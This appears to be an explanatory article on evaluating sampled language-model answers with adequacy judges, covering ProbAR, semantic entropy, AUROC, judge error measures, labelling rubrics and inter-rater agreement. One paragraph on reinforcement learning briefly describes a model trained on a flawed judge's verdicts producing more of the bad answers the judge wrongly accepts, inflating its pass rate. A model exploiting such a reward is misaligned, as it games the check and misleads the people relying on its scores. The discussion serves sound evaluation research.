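# Judging sampled language-model answers for adequacy with a classifier, and how reliable the judgements are

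## What an adequacy judgement is and what it is used for

An adequacy judgement is a judgement of whether an answer is an acceptable response to a prompt. Researchers who evaluate language models make these judgements by hand or use a classifier, a program that sorts answers into adequate and inadequate. The judgements matter most for open-ended questions, which can have several good answers that no answer key lists in full. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers can sample many answers and use the share judged adequate to estimate how reliably the model handles that prompt.

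### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the extended text. If the decoder picks at random according to the probabilities, repeated runs can produce different answers. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x, written p(y | x), is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The generator is the model whose answers are judged, and a sampled answer is one answer drawn at random in this way.

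Users can often change the sampling settings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the common ones: a high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them, while top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Any such setting changes the distribution of answers, so a claim about how often a generator answers well applies to the generator and its sampling settings together.

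As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Evaluators often treat the greedy answer as the generator's official one, but it may not resemble most of the samples. Suppose a generator is asked for the capital of France. Its first token is "Lyon" with probability 0.4, "Paris" with probability 0.3 and "It" with probability 0.3, and "It" always continues as "It's Paris". The greedy answer is Lyon, although six in ten samples will name Paris.

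Greedy answers are also not always repeatable or available. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that limited numerical precision can make even greedy decoding give different results on different runs. Some vendors have also withdrawn the settings that control sampling. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature, top-k and top-p (another way of discarding improbable tokens). A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters either. With such models, an evaluator has to use an ordinary sampled answer as the official one.

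### The judge and ProbAR

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, define a judge as a function a(x, y) that labels an answer y to a prompt x as adequate or inadequate. The judge may be a person, a classifier trained for the purpose or a language model with suitable instructions. An answer is adequate if it meets a stated criterion under at least one plausible reading of the prompt. The criterion varies with the task. For questions about a passage, Ilia and Aziz ask whether the answer is plausible given the passage. For next-word prediction, they ask whether the word keeps the text grammatical and comprehensible.

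Their measure ProbAR, the probability that the generator assigns to adequate responses, follows directly. Draw N answers, judge each one separately, and take the mean verdict:

ProbAR(x) ≈ (1/N) × Σ [a(x, yₙ) = adequate]

The bracket equals 1 when the judge accepts the n-th answer and 0 otherwise, so eight acceptances in ten samples give an estimate of 0.8. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the judge's true acceptance rate is 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. This error shrinks as N grows, and the estimate approaches the rate at which this judge accepts this generator's answers. That rate can still differ from the share of answers that are adequate, because more samples don't correct the judge's mistakes.

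### Reference answers, fluency and agreement

Many evaluations compare an answer with a list of reference answers known to be acceptable. A match is good evidence of adequacy, but a failure to match may only mean that the list is incomplete. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example prompt "Tell me a great scientist in 2025", for which nobody could list every correct answer. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, attribute the general problem to paraphrase, open-ended tasks, underspecified prompts and differences in users' perspectives. Their 2024 annotation scheme accordingly has a label for plausible answers that are missing from the references, and counts them as correct.

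Fluency is a much weaker guide. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output looks plausible on the surface and fluency does not distinguish one from another.

Agreement among samples is the more tempting substitute, since it needs no judge and no references. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. It then measures how widely the probability spreads over the clusters:

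SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

In one illustration, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if the answers are treated as three separate strings, and 0.33 if the two Paris answers are grouped into one cluster. A simpler version estimates p(c | x), the probability of cluster c given input x, as the fraction of samples that fall in c. Low entropy is usually read as high confidence in a single meaning, as in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026).

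Ilia and Aziz object that a spread of meanings indicates a problem only when the prompt has one right answer. They compare "What is the capital of France?" with "What is a date?", using six hypothetical models, A to F. The table follows their pattern, with ten invented answers per model. It uses the simpler version of semantic entropy and assumes the judge makes no mistakes.

| Prompt | Model | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | ProbAR |
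|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | A | Lyon 4, Paris 3, Marseille 2, Nice 1 | 1.28 | 0.3 |
| What is the capital of France? | B | Paris 9 (in several wordings), Lyon 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| What is a date? | C | a day in the calendar 2, a romantic meeting 2, a sweet fruit 2, the person one meets romantically 2, a concert on a tour 2 | 1.61 | 1.0 |
| What is a date? | D | a sweet fruit 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
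| What is a date? | E | a kind of boat 2, a sweet fruit 2, a unit of weight 2, a city in Spain 2, a musical instrument 2 | 1.61 | 0.2 |
| What is a date? | F | a unit of weight 9, a sweet fruit 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

The sum for model A is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28, and the other entropies are calculated the same way. The two measures agree that B is the more reliable model on the France question, but they disagree on the date question. Model C's answers are all correct but have the highest entropy possible with five clusters, the same as model E's answers, which are mostly wrong. Model F nearly always gives the same nonsensical answer, and its entropy is exactly the same as that of model B, which nearly always says Paris.

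Real generators show the same pattern as model C. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy increased from 48.0% to 61.7%, while the confidence score based on its semantic entropy fell from 60.8 to 45.2 on a 100-point scale. Clustering can add to the problem even when the answers do not conflict. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", which are placed in separate clusters because the first implies the second but not the reverse.

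### Selective answering and AUROC

Semantic entropy, with its sign reversed, and ProbAR can both serve as confidence measures, which the literature also calls "uncertainty quantifiers". A confidence measure is any score that should be higher when the generator's answer is more likely to be right. Its standard use is selective answering, or selective prediction, in which the system gives its answer only if the confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, which is the share of prompts that get an answer, and with a good confidence measure it raises the share of given answers that are correct.

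If the six rows above were six prompts to one generator, its official answer might be wrong in rows A (Lyon), E (a kind of boat) and F (a unit of weight) and right in the rest. Accepting answers with ProbAR above 0.5 would then keep B, C and D, which are all correct. Accepting answers with semantic entropy below 1 would give the same coverage by keeping B, D and F, but one of those three, F, is wrong.

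Any single threshold is arbitrary, so researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for a measure that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The six rows make nine pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. ProbAR ranks the correct answer higher in all nine, so its AUROC is 1. Semantic entropy ranks the correct answer higher in five pairs, ties in two (B with F, C with E) and ranks it lower in two (C with A, C with F), so its AUROC is (5 + 2 × 0.5)/9, or 0.67.

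The rows were chosen to show where the measures disagree, but on ordinary factual questions agreement does carry information about whether an answer is correct. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model. They also say that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change with the random seed, whereas Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist under every rephrasing and decoding setting they tried.

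ProbAR can also mislead, because it describes the whole distribution while the user sees only one answer. The generator from the earlier example, which gives Lyon as its greedy answer and Paris in six samples out of ten, has a ProbAR of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept the greedy answer, which is wrong.

### Measuring a judge's errors

So far the judge has been perfect. To find out how good a real one is, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels and, for the purpose, take the labels as the truth. Suppose people have labelled 100 answers and a classifier has judged the same ones:

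| | Truly adequate | Truly inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts | 64 | 5 | 69 |
| Classifier rejects | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly adequate answers that the classifier accepts, here 64/80 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of truly inadequate answers that it rejects, here 15/20 = 0.75. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are truly adequate, here 64/69 = 0.93. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 2 × 64 / (2 × 64 + 5 + 16) = 0.86. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.55. It is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge.

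Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. The classifier and the people agree on 79 answers in 100. The people accept 80% of the answers and the classifier accepts 69%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.80 × 0.69 = 0.552 of the answers and both would reject 0.20 × 0.31 = 0.062, so they would agree on 0.614 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) = 0.46.

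The choice among these measures matters. The next table adds a judge that accepts everything, applied to the same 100 answers, and the original classifier applied to a harder batch in which only 20 answers in 100 are adequate.

| Measure | Classifier, 80 adequate | Accepts everything, 80 adequate | Classifier, 20 adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
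| Precision | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0 | 0.42 |

A judge that accepts every answer gets a higher F1 than the classifier, although it would give every prompt a ProbAR of 1 and so provide no useful information. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, attribute this fault to the F1 formula, which leaves out correctly rejected answers. F1 also falls from 0.86 to 0.57 between the two batches, even though the classifier treats each kind of answer the same way in both. Kappa also changes between the batches, though less here, and Collot and colleagues add that it was designed to measure consistency between two raters rather than accuracy against a known truth.

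They recommend J or balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and a rescaled form of J. They argue that a judge multiplies real differences between generators by J. If two generators truly differ by 20 percentage points in their share of adequate answers, a judge with a J of 0.55 will show a gap of 11 points on average, provided its error rates are the same for both.

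### Where the verdicts go

Adequacy judgements are most commonly used to estimate accuracy. Developers run a generator on a set of prompts, have a judge mark the answers, and compare the pass rate with that of another generator or an earlier version. The classifier in the tables would understate accuracy on the easier batch, giving a pass rate of 69% when the true figure is 80%, and overstate it on the harder batch, giving 36% when the true figure is 20%.

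A system can also use the verdicts to decide when to abstain, by comparing ProbAR with a threshold, and to choose which answer to give. Ilia and Aziz tried a simple way of choosing, which picks at random among the samples that the classifier accepts and gives no answer if it accepts none. Compared with greedy answers, precision rose for two of their four generators, stayed level for one and fell for one. The usefulness of this method depends on the share of accepted answers that are adequate. On the harder batch, the classifier would raise the chance of picking an adequate answer from 20% to 44%, so most picks would still be inadequate.

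In reinforcement learning, a verdict can serve as the reward, say 1 for an adequate answer and 0 for an inadequate one. Each update then makes rewarded answers more likely. If the judge regularly accepts one kind of bad answer, training will make the model produce more answers of that kind, and the judge's pass rate will rise too.

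## Deciding what counts as adequate and labelling answers by hand

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so someone first has to write down what counts as adequate and apply it to real answers. This can be difficult even for simple questions. *Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of conversations about short passages. In one passage, a girl's mother finds a red book at the library and later a green one. The conversation mentions that the mother found "the book", and the next question is "What colour was it?" Ilia and Aziz list "Red", "Green" and "Do you mean the first book?" as plausible answers, so even a reply that names no colour can be acceptable.

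### Choosing a standard

The table applies five possible standards to two invented answers. The first is "Dark green", in answer to the library question. The second is "Nine", in answer to "How many planets are there?", asked about an old encyclopedia article that lists Pluto as a planet.

| Standard | "Dark green" | "Nine" |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the passage | Fails: the passage gives no shade | Passes |
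| Not contradicted by the passage | Passes | Passes |
| Plausible under some reading | Passes if "it" is the second book | Passes if the question is about the article |
| True in the world | Does not apply: the story is invented | Fails: there are eight |
| Useful to the asker | Fails if the asker meant the red book | Fails unless the asker is studying the article |

Support is the easiest standard to apply, because a labeller can point to the sentence that backs the answer. However, an answer that repeats a mistake in the passage counts as correct. Non-contradiction is looser and needs a second rule, since "It was heavy" contradicts nothing in the library story but doesn't answer the question. Ambiguous questions call for plausibility under some reading, but this depends heavily on which readings the labeller can imagine. A guide can limit this problem by requiring labellers to write down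 the reading they have in mind.

Truth is the natural standard when there is no passage. Judging it takes research, and the judgement needs a date because correct answers change. Usefulness is closest to what an asker wants, but labellers usually can't tell which book the asker meant, so two of them could reach opposite judgements on the answer "Green" for equally good reasons.

Ilia and Aziz had their human labellers judge answers by plausibility. For their classifiers, they tried the wordings "supported", "not contradicted" and "plausible". They note that an application could also require answers to be, for example, coherent and free of toxic text.

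For questions about a passage, a workable criterion combines two of the standards. The answer must respond to the question under a reading that the labeller can state, and the passage must support what the answer asserts. Under this criterion, "Green" passes but "Dark green" fails. For questions without a passage, the second requirement can instead be that the answer is true on a stated date.

Labellers should also be given exactly the same context as the generator. Guo and colleagues made ambiguity more common by showing only the last one or two turns of each conversation. They also favoured questions that a model answered correctly with the full conversation but wrongly with the shortened one. A labeller who had read the full conversation might see only one reading of a question and reject answers that were reasonable given the shortened version.

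### Collecting several acceptable answers

Guo and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker decided whether a question was ambiguous. If it was, the worker wrote a clarifying question, the possible replies, and an answer for each reply. In the library example, the reply "Yes" leads to the answer red, and "No, the second" leads to green. The researchers told workers to take a general reader's view, not give a personal opinion. Workers marked 994 of the 8,615 questions as ambiguous. In a sample of 50 of these, about half were ambiguous because it was unclear what a word such as "it" or "she" referred to.

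This procedure links every answer to a reading, but the list includes only the readings one worker thought of. Guo and colleagues had a second worker write clarifying questions for some of the same items and compared 50 pairs. In 26% of them, the two questions addressed different ambiguities. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) adds that the dataset does not state the interpretations explicitly, so a labeller has to reconstruct them from the clarifying exchange.

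*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) started from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer and, where there were several, wrote a slightly edited question to go with each. For a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, they gave 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November 2001 for the release in British cinemas. The edited questions make it easy to see which reading of the original question an answer fits. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), AmbigQA is still the standard dataset for research on ambiguity and clarification.

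Min and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding all the answers to a question. For each development and test question, two workers searched independently, and a third reviewed their lists unless they matched exactly. The average F1 between the two workers' lists was only 60.8%. For each training question, one worker searched and nobody reviewed the list. Of the training questions, 47% ended up with several answers, compared with over half of the development and test questions. Min and colleagues suspect that the workers who searched alone missed some answers.

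Lists also go out of date. For questions such as "When does the new family guy season come out?", workers covered at most the three latest events before 1 January 2018, so a correct answer about a later season is not on the list.

For some prompts, it is not worth trying to list the adequate answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) excludes open-ended questions from its quality scores. It also excludes questions like "Who won?", for which the only available reference answer is a general request for more detail.

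### Seven labels and two verdicts

Ilia and Aziz's labelling scheme allows for gaps in the lists of reference answers. Of its seven labels, wrong and unable to answer count as inadequate. The other five count as adequate: a full match with one plausible answer, a partial match with one, several plausible answers, all plausible answers, and plausible but not in the references. The next table applies the scheme to ten invented samples for the library question.

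| Sampled answer | Count | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | Full match | Adequate |
| Red | 1 | Full match | Adequate |
| Do you mean the first book? | 1 | Full match | Adequate |
| The first was red and the second was green | 1 | Several plausible answers | Adequate |
| Do you mean the one from the Mystery section? | 1 | Plausible but not in the references | Adequate |
| Green, and Angie found it | 1 | Partial match | Adequate |
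| Brown | 1 | Wrong | Inadequate |
| I don't know | 1 | Unable to answer | Inadequate |

ProbAR is 0.8 here. An evaluator might reject one answer because the mother, not Angie, found the book, which lowers ProbAR to 0.7. Someone building a system that must always name a colour would reject the two clarifying questions as well, and get 0.5. Fine labels allow some of these changes without relabelling, but not all, because the partial-match label covers both an incomplete answer and a complete one with something added, and a full match can be either a colour or a clarifying question.

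Ilia and Aziz applied the scheme to 50 ambiguous questions from Abg-CoQA, with ten sampled answers per question from each of four generators, or 2,000 answers in all. The generators were models from the older OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. One of the two authors labelled each item and could see the reference answers.

Sampling only ambiguous questions supplies plenty of hard cases. But only 11.5% of the questions in Abg-CoQA are ambiguous, even though its makers tried to raise the share, so a classifier's error rates on these labels may not hold for ordinary questions. Ten samples per generator are enough to calculate a human ProbAR for every question. However, all 40 answers to a question depend on the same passage and much the same understanding of it, so the 2,000 labels carry less information than labels for 2,000 different questions would.

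Showing labellers the references saves time and alerts them to readings that are easy to miss. It may also bias borderline verdicts towards the references, even though one label is explicitly for plausible answers outside them. The adequacy classifiers that Ilia and Aziz tested were not given the references, so some of the classifiers' disagreements with the labels may come from having less information. As a precaution, labellers can judge each answer both before and after seeing the references and record both verdicts.

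Having one author label each item takes little work, and nobody knows the criterion better. But it doesn't measure how far another person would agree, and the author has a stake in the method being tested, which could bias the labels. Hiding which generator wrote each answer would reduce that risk. In their 2026 study, Ilia and Aziz had one person label greedy answers in twelve sets of 100, and added a second person for two of the sets.

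### Rules for borderline answers

Evaluators who use a language model as the judge have to write their rules into its instructions, and reasonable rules can differ considerably. *Cortex* (2026) has three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted) and is strict about incomplete answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) scores answers 1 or 0 and sets unresolved cases aside for review. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the listed one. The table shows how four kinds of answer would be graded under each rubric's wording.

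| Rubric | Only part of the answer | Right answer plus a false claim | "I don't know" | Acceptable but unlisted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilia and Aziz | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate | Adequate |
| *Cortex* | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Incorrect | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |

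An incomplete answer should pass if it leaves out only what the question already makes clear, and fail if it leaves out something that was asked for. The grading instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) include the first half of this rule. For the AmbigQA question of when the Manhattan Project began and ended, "1939" should fail because it answers only half the question. The grading rules should also state how precise numbers must be. The grading template in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which many later evaluations reuse, requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the listed answer. If the listed answer is 120k, 124k and 115k pass and 113k fails.

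If an answer offers several alternatives, each should be acceptable by itself under some reading of the question. "The first was red and the second was green" passes this test. "Paris or Lyon" fails it as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", although it arguably covers the right answer. A stricter guide could require the answer to state which reading each alternative answers.

The safest default is to reject an answer when the labeller can show that part of it is false. The template in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* does this, and allows hedging as long as the answer contains the whole listed answer and nothing incorrect. Answers with false additions should have their own label, so that an evaluator who cares only about the central fact can still count them as adequate later. The choice of whether to reject them affects more answers as answers get longer,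 and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) notes that modern systems often give elaborate responses even to narrow questions.

Refusals and "I don't know" should count as inadequate in ProbAR, because the user gets no answer, but labellers should record them separately from errors. If generator G returns six right and four wrong answers in ten samples, and generator H returns six right answers and "I don't know" four times, both have a ProbAR of 0.6, yet H is right whenever it attempts an answer. *SimpleQA Verified* takes the harmonic mean of the share correct overall and the share correct among attempts, which is 0.60 for G and 0.75 for H. However, if the passage does not contain the answer, "The passage doesn't say" is correct and should pass.

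A clarifying question differs from a refusal because it can move the conversation forward. It should count as adequate if the original question is ambiguous and the reply names a concrete reading, as "Do you mean the first book?" does. If the reply didn't have to name a reading, a generator that always replied "What do you mean?" would have a ProbAR of 1 on a set of ambiguous questions.

Labellers should judge an unlisted answer by the criterion, not by the reference list. When they accept one, they should add it to the references and check whether they rejected the same answer earlier. Some cases will remain open because the labeller cannot find the necessary evidence. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* marks these "needs review" and warns against treating a claim as false merely because the evidence does not mention it. Evaluators should report the number of such cases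 next to the results, since dropping them without saying so could raise or lower ProbAR.

### Scores with a cut-off

Labellers may prefer to score qualities that come in degrees. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies open-ended tasks such as writing stories, jokes and poems. Its rubric gives each output three scores from 1 to 10, for grammar, for meaning and relevance, and for overall quality. A threshold of 9 on all three turns the scores into a yes-or-no verdict. To check the rubric, three of the authors each scored the same 100 outputs. Krippendorff's alpha for the overall scores was 0.759, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

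That figure measures agreement on the ten-point scale, not on the verdicts. Two people who score an output 8 and 10 are close on the scale but reach opposite verdicts, while two who score it 2 and 7 are far apart but both reject it. The paper also calls scores above 9 valid and scores below 9 invalid, which leaves a score of exactly 9 undefined, and a labelling guide has to settle such details.

The minimum score for counting an answer as adequate can greatly change how many answers are accepted. Banayeeanzade and colleagues print eleven example stories with scores from a language-model judge: six scored 10, two scored 8, two scored 7 and one scored 5. A minimum of 9 accepts six of the eleven, a minimum of 8 accepts eight, and a minimum of 7 accepts ten. One of the stories that scored 8 is a fluent sentence about a snowflake that many readers would accept, despite a stray asterisk near the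 start. The stories were chosen as illustrations, so these proportions don't measure how often the model writes well.

A graded rubric suits tasks where quality is a matter of degree, provided the evaluator keeps the separate scores and reports results for nearby thresholds. For factual answers, named labels are more informative, because a score of 7 could mean a true answer with bad spelling or a well-written answer with a false date, and no threshold can separate the two.

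### Revising the guide while grading

Few people can write all these rules in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests grading criteria and builds automatic checks to apply them. The practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

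Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of those criteria while grading. Their study had nine participants using one tool, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and the task was picking names out of tweets rather than answering questions. Still, the same thing could easily happen with the library question, where a labeller may not think about clarifying questions until a generator produces one.

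Drift can improve a guide, but it can also distort a comparison. If an evaluator relaxes a rule after grading some of one generator's answers and before grading another's, part of the difference between their grades will come from the changed rule. Trying to be consistent with earlier grades does not solve this. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to match previous ones, and so recorded a verdict they no longer believed.

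A better approach is to start with a trial round that mixes answers from all the generators. One participant in the study thought that everyone should look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. The evaluator can then revise the guide, settle its wording, relabel the trial answers and move on to new ones. If a later case requires another change, the evaluator needs to relabel every earlier answer that the new rule affects.

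Dividing the judgement into smaller questions also helps. Three participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind at once and wanted to grade each one separately. For the library question, a labeller could first record which book the answer refers to and then whether the passage supports everything in the answer. The evaluator can work out the verdict from those two entries, and can do so again if the criterion changes.

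## How much human judges disagree and how to handle it

Two people who apply the same labelling guide will sometimes reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. This limits how well any classifier can do, since one that always matched the first person would still sometimes disagree with the second. Disagreement can have many causes, such as a careless click or an ambiguous question, and each needs a different remedy.

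### Measured agreement

In their 2026 study, Ilia and Aziz each marked Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers to short factual questions as correct or incorrect. They judged answers to 100 questions from TriviaQA and 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, and could see the reference answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on AmbigQA.

The rating guide made agreement easier. Raters were told to accept a response that contained at least one reference answer, to reject refusals and nonsense, and normally not to check additional claims, so much of their work was looking for a reference answer in the response. The two kappas suggest that ambiguity lowers agreement, but the samples were small and chance could explain the gap. If each rater accepted about half of the answers, the standard errors would be about 0.05 and 0.07, and the difference of 0.13 would be only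 1.6 times its standard error.

Longer answers leave more room for judgement. *ORCA* (Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues, 2025) collected several ratings for each open-ended answer to questions about audio recordings, such as which instruments are playing. The raters were 37 volunteers at a research workshop and the paper's authors. They read the question, a reference answer with a short explanation of why it was right, and the answer to be rated. They could listen to the recording if the text was not enough. They scored correctness from 1 to 5 and could flag problems, such as an incomplete question or a wrong reference.

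On the first two sets of questions, 3,580 answers received an average of 2.7 ratings each, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76. The researchers then reviewed the flagged questions and discarded the ratings for 545 of them, about a third of all ratings. Alpha was 0.59 among the discarded ratings and 0.82 among the rest, so faulty questions and references had evidently caused some of the disagreement. An evaluator who uses an uncleaned benchmark should expect an alpha closer to 0.76. The final dataset, which includes a third set of questions, has 9,663 ratings of 3,699 answers.

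Several ratings per answer also show how much opinions vary. One answer named trumpets and trombones but left out the tubas, and its ratings were 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Another explained the humour of a frantic drum solo by referring to a clown, and its ratings were 1, 3, 3 and 5. The means are similar, at 3.4 and 3.0, but the variances are 0.3 and 2.7. The raters agreed that the first answer was partly right but disagreed about the second. Sedláček and colleagues then trained a model to predict the distribution of ratings.

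Two studies are at opposite extremes of agreement between human raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) analyses readability scores from 1 to 5 that nine computer science students had given to each of 124 pieces of Java code. Alpha was only 0.23. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 responses from a very small language model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967.

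The tasks explain part of this difference. Readability is largely a matter of taste, while Tiwari's prompts included factual questions and mathematics. The statistics also differ, and a correlation depends heavily on how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose each rater's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 27 points, two raters will correlate at 27² / (27² + 5²) = 0.967. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, they will correlate at 0.5, although their errors are the same size. Tiwari's generator was weak and may well have produced both passable and hopeless answers, which are easy to tell apart.

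Correlation also ignores constant differences in strictness. If one rater scored every answer 20 points below another, their scores would correlate perfectly, but the raters would still disagree about which answers passed a cut-off. This was not a problem in Tiwari's study, where a statistic that falls when raters differ in strictness was also close to 1.

A better test of the rating scale keeps the raters the same. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues had two experts label 100 replies that language models gave after users challenged their answers. Kappa was 0.91 for whether the reply contained an explicit apology, but 0.54 for whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Merging those four options into two raised kappa to 0.67, which closed about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap is probably there because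 raters can see an apology in the wording but have to interpret whether the model changed its position.

### The effect of the base rate

Kappa changed only slightly with the share of adequate answers in the earlier classifier example, but the effect can be much larger. The table compares two invented batches of 100 answers. In each batch, two judges agree on 90 answers and disagree on 10, and each judge accepts five of those 10.

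| | Mostly adequate batch | Evenly mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 88 | 45 |
| Both reject | 2 | 45 |
| They split | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 87% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

In the first batch, each judge accepts 93 answers. Two judges who accepted answers independently at that rate would agree on 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.870 of the answers, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) = 0.23. In the second batch, chance agreement is 0.5, so the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

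Kappa can change with the share of adequate answers even when the judges are equally accurate. If two judges each correctly label 95% of adequate answers and 95% of inadequate ones, and their errors are independent, they will agree 90.5% of the time whatever the mix. But kappa will be 0.81 if half of the answers are adequate and 0.45 if 95% are.

In a study by Alnasser and colleagues, experts agreed on whose authority the model relied on in 82% of replies, and on what happened to its original claim in 69%. The kappas were nearly equal, at 0.56 and 0.54, because the implied chance agreement was about 59% for the first label and 33% for the second.

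A low kappa can still be a useful warning. In the mostly adequate batch, both judges rejected only 2 of the 12 answers that at least one of them rejected. They agreed fairly consistently on which answers to accept but not on which to reject, so their labels would be a poor basis for estimating a classifier's specificity. Evaluators should publish the counts behind kappa, including how many of the answers the judges disagreed on were accepted by each judge.

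### Telling the causes apart

Agreement figures do not show why people disagree. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), Chew, Eckman and colleagues adapt a model from survey research and psychology to the labelling of data:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here Y is the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t, and μ is the item's true label. The other terms are sources of error: β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is a stable tendency of the rater, and σ is a momentary lapse. In one of the paper's examples, a rater first accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth and later rejects it, which suggests a lapse. In another, one rater accepts a true claim about vitamin D both times and another rejects it both times, which suggests a lasting difference between the raters, such as in medical knowledge.

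Repeated labelling can show how much disagreement comes from slips. Suppose two raters label the same 100 answers twice, a few weeks apart. Each gives a different verdict the second time on 4 answers, and in each round they disagree with each other on 10. If slips are random and equally common in both raters, there is a 4% chance that exactly one of any two verdicts is a slip. Let D be the share of answers on which the raters' considered verdicts differ. The observed disagreement is then

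0.10 = D × 0.96 + (1 − D) × 0.04

which gives D = 0.065. About six of the ten disagreements reflect stable differences, and slips cause the other four. If the raters remember their earlier verdicts, however, this method will underestimate the slips.

Repeating the judgements alone cannot distinguish the stable causes of disagreement, because a strict rater and a poorly informed one may each repeat their own verdicts every time. The table lists patterns and checks that can distinguish them.

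| Cause | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater changes their verdict on the same answer | Ask for a second label after a delay |
| Unequal knowledge | One rater differs consistently, mainly on one subject | Show both raters the same evidence |
| Strictness | One rater rejects more answers on every subject | Compare acceptance rates on the same answers |
| Ambiguous question | Raters split on several answers to one question | Have each rater write down their reading |
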